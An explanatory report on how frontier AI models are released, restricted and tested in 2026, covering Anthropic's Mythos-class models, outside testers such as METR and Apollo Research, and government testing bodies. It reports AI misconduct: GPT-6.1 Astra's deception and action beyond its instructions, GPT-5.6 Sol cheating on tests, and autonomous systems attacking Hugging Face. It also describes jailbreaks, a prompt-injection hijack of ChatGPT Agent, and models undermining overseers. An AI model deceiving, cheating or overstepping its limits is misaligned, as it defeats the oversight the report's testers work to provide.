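The reported total includes some flaws that Anthropic passed on without checking, at the maintainers' request. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site.

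Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic says the figure is low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publishing it had not run out, and because some maintainers patch without announcing it. But several maintainers also told the company they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The number of discoveries therefore overstates the value of early access, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed.

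### Checking the capability claims

Few outsiders could test the model during this period. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus relays one sceptic's complaint that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. AISI did have access, and it reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

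*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit, which is a working method of attacking it. Anthropic had announced the two skills together.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Glasswing partners received was much stronger.

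The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a better model, but the partners had also received up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a security startup, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

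The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This is the closest the review comes to an equal comparison, though it covers only one program, in which flaws were unusually hard to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves people time.

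If the largest improvement was in writing exploits, public access without safeguards would have helped attackers most with the part of their work that earlier models did badly. Defenders could have done much of their search for vulnerabilities with models already on sale. The review therefore supports restricting the model more strongly than it supports the claim that partners needed this particular model.

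### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had offered a public version after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

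Vetted users got the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. In the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also flag harmless requests. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

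Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. It therefore began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

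These results are a reasonable case for releasing the model, but they do not fit well with the statement of 2 June. The final tests were presumably under way by then, so the statement may have been worded cautiously. Anthropic also decided for itself when the evidence was good enough, and it had no obligation to wait while AISI's attack was unfinished.

After the export-control suspension, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to vetted users, even though the public already had access to a filtered Mythos-class model.

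### A release that OpenAI cancelled

A staged release works as a check only if some models fail it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

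OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). The cancellation is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own tests even when that means giving up a valuable model. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the newspaper had reported it.

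The problem also differed from the one with Mythos Preview, where Anthropic worried about what attackers would do with a capable model. Vetting users can reduce that danger, but it does much less about a model that deceives the people it works for, since a trustworthy company can be deceived too. Withholding a model from customers also does not stop its developer from using it internally. OpenAI recognised this with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass an alignment test (a check of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before staff could use it.

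### Managed access in biology

Vetted access also applies to biology, where it is often called managed access. Researchers want help designing proteins and gene therapies, and some of that help could also assist someone making a dangerous virus.

A tool that improves a therapy might also improve a weapon. Anthropic illustrates this overlap with adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Without being trained for the task, its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Shell assembly is the simplest such trait to predict, so this is far from designing a working virus.

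When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including ordinary ones. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain this was enough. It planned to give a small number of vetted researchers from a variety of life science organisations a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

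Managed early access serves a different purpose in biology, where defences take far longer to deploy than a software patch. It mainly lets useful research continue while the developer makes its safeguards more precise, and the restrictions on everyone else may have to last for years.

Vetting users also works only for models that stay on a provider's server. Many specialised biological models come from universities and research institutes that publish the weights. The Arc Institute published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in 2025, but it had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Open models have to rely on precautions like this instead of vetting, and users can try to undo them by fine-tuning.

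### How much time restriction buys

How long a restriction protects anyone depends largely on the open-weight lag, the time an open model takes to match the best closed one.

The newest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, came out 64 days after its closed equivalent. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at release.

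Other estimates are mostly longer. In April, DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing unit, reached a similar result for the same open model, GLM-5.2. It found that the model's cyber abilities in June matched those of a closed model from February, and that its safeguards let it help develop exploits. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. Defenders may therefore have longer in cybersecurity than the general gap suggests.

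A simple calculation, with round numbers for illustration, shows how the lag limits a staged release. Let T be the number of months from the first group's access to general release. Let L be the number of months from the same starting date until someone publishes comparable weights. Attackers can use whichever comes first, so the defenders' head start is at most the smaller of the two:

head start ≤ min(T, L)

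Suppose L is four months. If the developer opens the model to everyone after two months, defenders have at most two months, and a longer restriction could have given them up to two more. If it waits nine months, defenders still have at most four, and for the last five months legitimate users go without the model while attackers can use an open one.

The formula leaves out safeguards on the released version. If these work, general release does not give attackers the dangerous abilities, and the head start can last until someone breaks the safeguards or publishes comparable weights. With T at 2 and L at 4, good safeguards could double the head start. The formula also leaves out rival closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Mythos Preview was announced, and Transformer judged GPT-5.5 only slightly worse than Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, so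 anyone who could defeat OpenAI's safeguards did not have to wait for an open model.

T and L are not independent either. Developers of open models can train on a closed model's answers, and restricting that model gives them fewer answers to use, so a longer restriction may lengthen the lag. A head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs, and the patching figures for open-source software make that doubtful.

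Published lags also start from a different date. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but the defenders' head start begins when the first group gets access. For Mythos Preview, T was about two months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November, almost seven months after the Mythos announcement. If general ability is a fair guide, L was at most seven months, though it may have been longer for cybersecurity. This roughly matches Anthropic's estimate in June that other companies would produce models of this class in 6 to 12 months. The general release therefore came well before open models caught up, and how much of the remaining head start defenders kept depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

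### Who gets in first

Early access to Mythos went mostly to large companies in April. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Smaller competitors may have had similar flaws in their software and no such tool to find them. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States also worried that the restriction put them at a disadvantage. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the warnings about Mythos "incredible marketing" and likened them to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter.

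Anthropic responds that it selects organisations whose code many others depend on. For most Glasswing partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, small firms that have never used the model benefit too. The June expansion also made the group less American and less dominated by technology companies.

Early access for Glasswing partners works well for shared software, but it does not help a hospital whose own staff wrote its booking system, because no partner will scan that code. It also leaves early users with a commercial advantage, since Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that they could learn to use before their competitors. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by early June it had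 announced access for only about 200 organisations. Anthropic chose them itself, and because it sells access to its models, it has a commercial reason to favour large customers.

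## Independent testing organisations

Developers choose their outside testers. The practice dates from early 2023, when OpenAI let ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, test early versions of GPT-4 before release. The team did its early tests under non-disclosure agreements and said afterwards that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Outside testing has since become routine at OpenAI. Several organisations tested early versions of GPT-5 for deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work for long periods without help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

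Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test whatever they like and publish the results. An invited tester's freedom to do the same depends on the terms of the engagement and on who can change them.

### One engagement from start to finish

From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Some people in the field worry that AI systems will start building more powerful successors with little human help, and that development will then move too fast to control.

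Anthropic held nearly all the power at the start because it made the offer voluntarily and chose METR as the tester. It could have picked a more lenient tester or none. METR could negotiate or refuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. METR also got the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

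Anthropic then decided what METR could see, and gave it generous access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

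METR had the most control over the analysis. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but called this conclusion highly uncertain.

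In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's private report helps to explain the disagreement. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. Only someone with access to both versions could have told the public that Anthropic was less certain than its public statement suggested.

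The developer decides whether to change anything in response to a tester's findings, but the tester can keep a fault on record. METR did this with an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote a second review covering the expected changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original one.

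METR also drew on private material from its previous review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the sabotage report with five passages left out of the public version, a draft internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about it.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said it could hardly describe some of the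 redactions without revealing what they covered.

METR published both documents on 5 November, a week after the work ended, and included its conclusions about risk in full. But it had no authority to make Anthropic act on those conclusions, and readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

On this question, an invited tester learned something that no one could have learned by downloading the model's weights, which don't contain the company's headcount, computing budget or staff interviews.

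### Testing one model before release

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was narrower. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, to a version without safeguards and to the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about its safety practices. The model cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR did not trust the resulting measurement.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's write-up of its test (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, which it considers reasonable, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

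In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers that show how far this right can extend. The excerpts define confidential information to include the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. Testers must get written approval before they publish research from the engagement. One excerpt lets them publish results from models already available to the public, and ends most confidentiality after two years. Under the strictest of these terms, a tester could find a serious fault before release and be unable to report it or explain why.

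OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its testing methods rather than run their own tests. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks reviewing the method and recommended changes. OpenAI then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest. This is a better response than most reviews get, because readers can judge the reasons.

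A test of the finished model comes late, even if the tester is fully independent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons to start earlier. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls, which a tester cannot examine through an API. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

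### Reviewing a whole company

METR tried a broader design in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone was releasing a model.

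Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

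Any company could also withdraw before approving the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew because it disliked its private report. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

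METR said that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Customers choosing between suppliers, or legislators deciding which companies need attention, would have wanted those comparisons most.

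### Testers inside the company

The third design places testers inside the company for months. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

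Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team's six members have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

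| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | An agreed task for each assessor, with access chosen to suit it |
| Veto | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
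| Delay | METR published its November assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to postpone publication |

Anthropic's terms are more generous on paper, at least for METR. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. The November assessment shows how much evidence a developer can remove when it has the right to redact. However, the assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so it may have followed a different agreement. METR's next report will be a better test of whether redactions stay narrow.

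OpenAI's assessors each have a separate job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training.

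Transluce has published its conditions in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which sits above OpenAI's management, will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

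The rule against publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. The rule would also apply if OpenAI cancelled a model's release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept using the model internally. Transluce could test that model but could not tell the public what it found.

OpenAI also limits what assessors can learn from its staff and what they can publish from those conversations. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company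 before a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a problem without management knowing would have to go to someone other than the assessors.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

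Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners and valuable questions, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

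Readers need a way to compare a six-week review with an eleven-week one, or a test through an API with interviews on site. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The paper defines an audit as using deep and secure access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards.

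The paper recommends AAL-1, the best existing practice in January 2026, as the minimum for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important, so every audit possible today assumes some honesty by the company.

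By this description, METR's weeks-long review at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although METR studied one question and did not examine most of the company's safety work. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold. METR's agreement that risk was low applied to the models of 15 July, which were nearly four months old when METR published.

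Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or AVERI, which would all gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to check the paper's estimate of demand, but it has little bearing on the levels.

The other standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), concerns the tester's working conditions and is published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Readers can then look for restrictions in a common format, which is more useful than each tester deciding what to mention.

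AEF-1 also requires testers to have a public policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, such as universal jailbreaks, from flaws in a model's behaviour, which make up most of Transluce's findings. Transluce warns developers about security vulnerabilities before publishing them, because criminals could use them and the developer can fix them. The same distinction would help in deciding when a developer may delay a report. That September, OpenAI set out principles for assessors in which it asked for time to fix findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but much less for a finding that a company's tests are poor, which no attacker can exploit directly.

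Standards for testers do not define what counts as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An audit would therefore rest on opaque judgement. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that the field can develop standards.

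Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer. Developers would state specific safety claims, and testers would try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan. One of the four claims in that work is that models have not tried to undermine their overseers during internal use. A single clear example would refute this claim, but confirming it is much harder, because testers who find no example could have missed one that the model hid well. Cotra's objection is therefore strongest when an audit finds no problems.

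### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no money for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both AI companies cover computing costs. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but a tester that hopes for another contract may still want to avoid offending its client.

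Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to judge by this standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's business, but it earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, and a damaging report about a leading model could hurt those sales.

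Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its work in the new programme is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but the public should not rely on it as a watchdog.

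In all three designs the developer chooses the tester, which Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers a fatal flaw. METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them, as METR discloses. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task. Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a government's bank supervisor does not need the bank's permission.

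METR's record since then is a partial answer. About seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and it told the public how much evidence the company had withheld. This was not a very hard test of METR's independence, because the finding supported Amodei's public argument. In September, he had already named AI's role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. METR's criticism of the February report was less convenient for Anthropic, but METR still agreed with the company that the risk was very low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found a danger that Anthropic denied and that would force the company to give up a major release.

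### Proposed remedies

Testers have pressed for openness about the terms they work under. Apollo Research calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the OpenAI pilot. METR's redaction statements serve the same purpose. Such statements give companies a reason to withhold less by revealing when they withhold a great deal, but readers cannot tell from them whether the missing evidence would have changed their minds.

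To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend that testers disclose all financial relationships. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's new protocols already include conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that do not tie them to the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and let a third party assign the testers. Developers would then no longer choose their testers or pay them directly, so this addresses more of Gyges's objection than disclosure does. The assigned testers would still need either the developer's consent or a law to enter the company.

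Other proposals would protect people who test models without an invitation. A researcher who probes a chatbot for dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. It calls on developers to run disclosure programmes for a wide range of flaws and to promise legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to people who report them in good faith. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. Certain strings of characters, for example, switched off refusals in GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

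Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours too, but would limit them to researchers who follow established practices, so that the protection doesn't excuse people who cause harm. A safe harbour would let researchers investigate subjects not covered by any developer's contract, and publish without asking for approval. Researchers would still have only an ordinary customer's access, with the filters on and no access to the model's internals.

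## Government testing bodies

The testers in the last section could test a company's models only with its consent, and they knew only what a private organisation may lawfully know. A government has classified knowledge, so if a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, people who design such weapons can check the answer. It can also pass laws that let a public body demand access to a model, order changes or fine the developer. A public body is funded by taxes rather than fees, so it does not lose a client when it reports something unwelcome.

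No government tester yet has all of these advantages. The American and British testers have access to secrets and public money, but they see models before release only when developers agree. The European Union has had strong legal powers since August 2026, but by early December it had not used them to open a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. All three also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to withhold a result.

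| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | A developer offers a model | A developer offers a model, or AISI picks one already released | The Commission suspects a breach of the law or a serious risk |
| Who tests | CAISI; the National Security Agency leads on classified cyber tests | AISI | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints |
| What access | Whatever the developer agrees to, often with safeguards removed | Whatever the developer agrees to, often with safeguards removed | The Commission can demand access, including to source code |
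| Who sees the result | The developer and the government | The developer and the government; AISI publishes many results | The Commission and the developer |
| What can follow | Voluntary fixes | Voluntary fixes | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |

### CAISI's voluntary agreements

The US testing unit, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order. It kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

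Agreements with individual companies let CAISI test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older two to match the current administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

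Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. Its agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Access to these specialists is a government tester's clearest advantage over a nonprofit such as METR, because they know which answers would really help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

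CAISI cannot order developers to act on its findings, but developers have done so. In 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's engineers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that feeds the agent false instructions, and could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day. A fix like this is inexpensive and protects the company's own customers, so it does not show how a company would respond to a finding that called for delaying a major release.

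The public has no right to see any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier company. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the three new agreements, without explanation.

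CAISI answers to political superiors rather than to a client. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 created a second route for government testing, covering only cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) had 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

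Section 3(a) requires a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The day after the signing, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published its researchers' comments on the order in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). James Sanders found the secrecy unusual, because evaluators often hide their test questions but routinely publish their methods and results, even on cyber risks. He also described a dilemma in setting the threshold, since one that rises over time catches only the most advanced models, while a fixed one catches a growing share of all models.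 A secret threshold gives officials more freedom to choose, but outsiders have to trust their choice.

Daniel Remler, another of the think tank's researchers, accepted that the NSA has the technical expertise but could not see why it should lead instead of CAISI. Foreign governments and companies may hesitate to adopt American models if an American spy agency decides which ones are sensitive.

Section 3(b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. The first lets developers ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as covered. The order does not specify what happens if a developer disagrees with the answer.

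Under the second, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the first vetted users get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to vetted security firms on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government would get it on 1 September at the earliest, but the company could wait until 28 September and still be within "up to 30 days". Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the longest review under the order is roughly as long as the shortest one the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

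An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Some in the industry considered that too long, and Trump reportedly withdrew the draft after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that regulation would slow the country in its race with China.

Under the third part, developers and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access. This would address a weakness of Project Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the partners itself, although officials also favour some partners over others. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS worried that allied governments would have to keep pleading with Washington and Silicon Valley for tools they need to protect themselves. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, had received access to Mythos only that week, about two months after Anthropic announced it.

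**Section 3(c)** states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing AI models.

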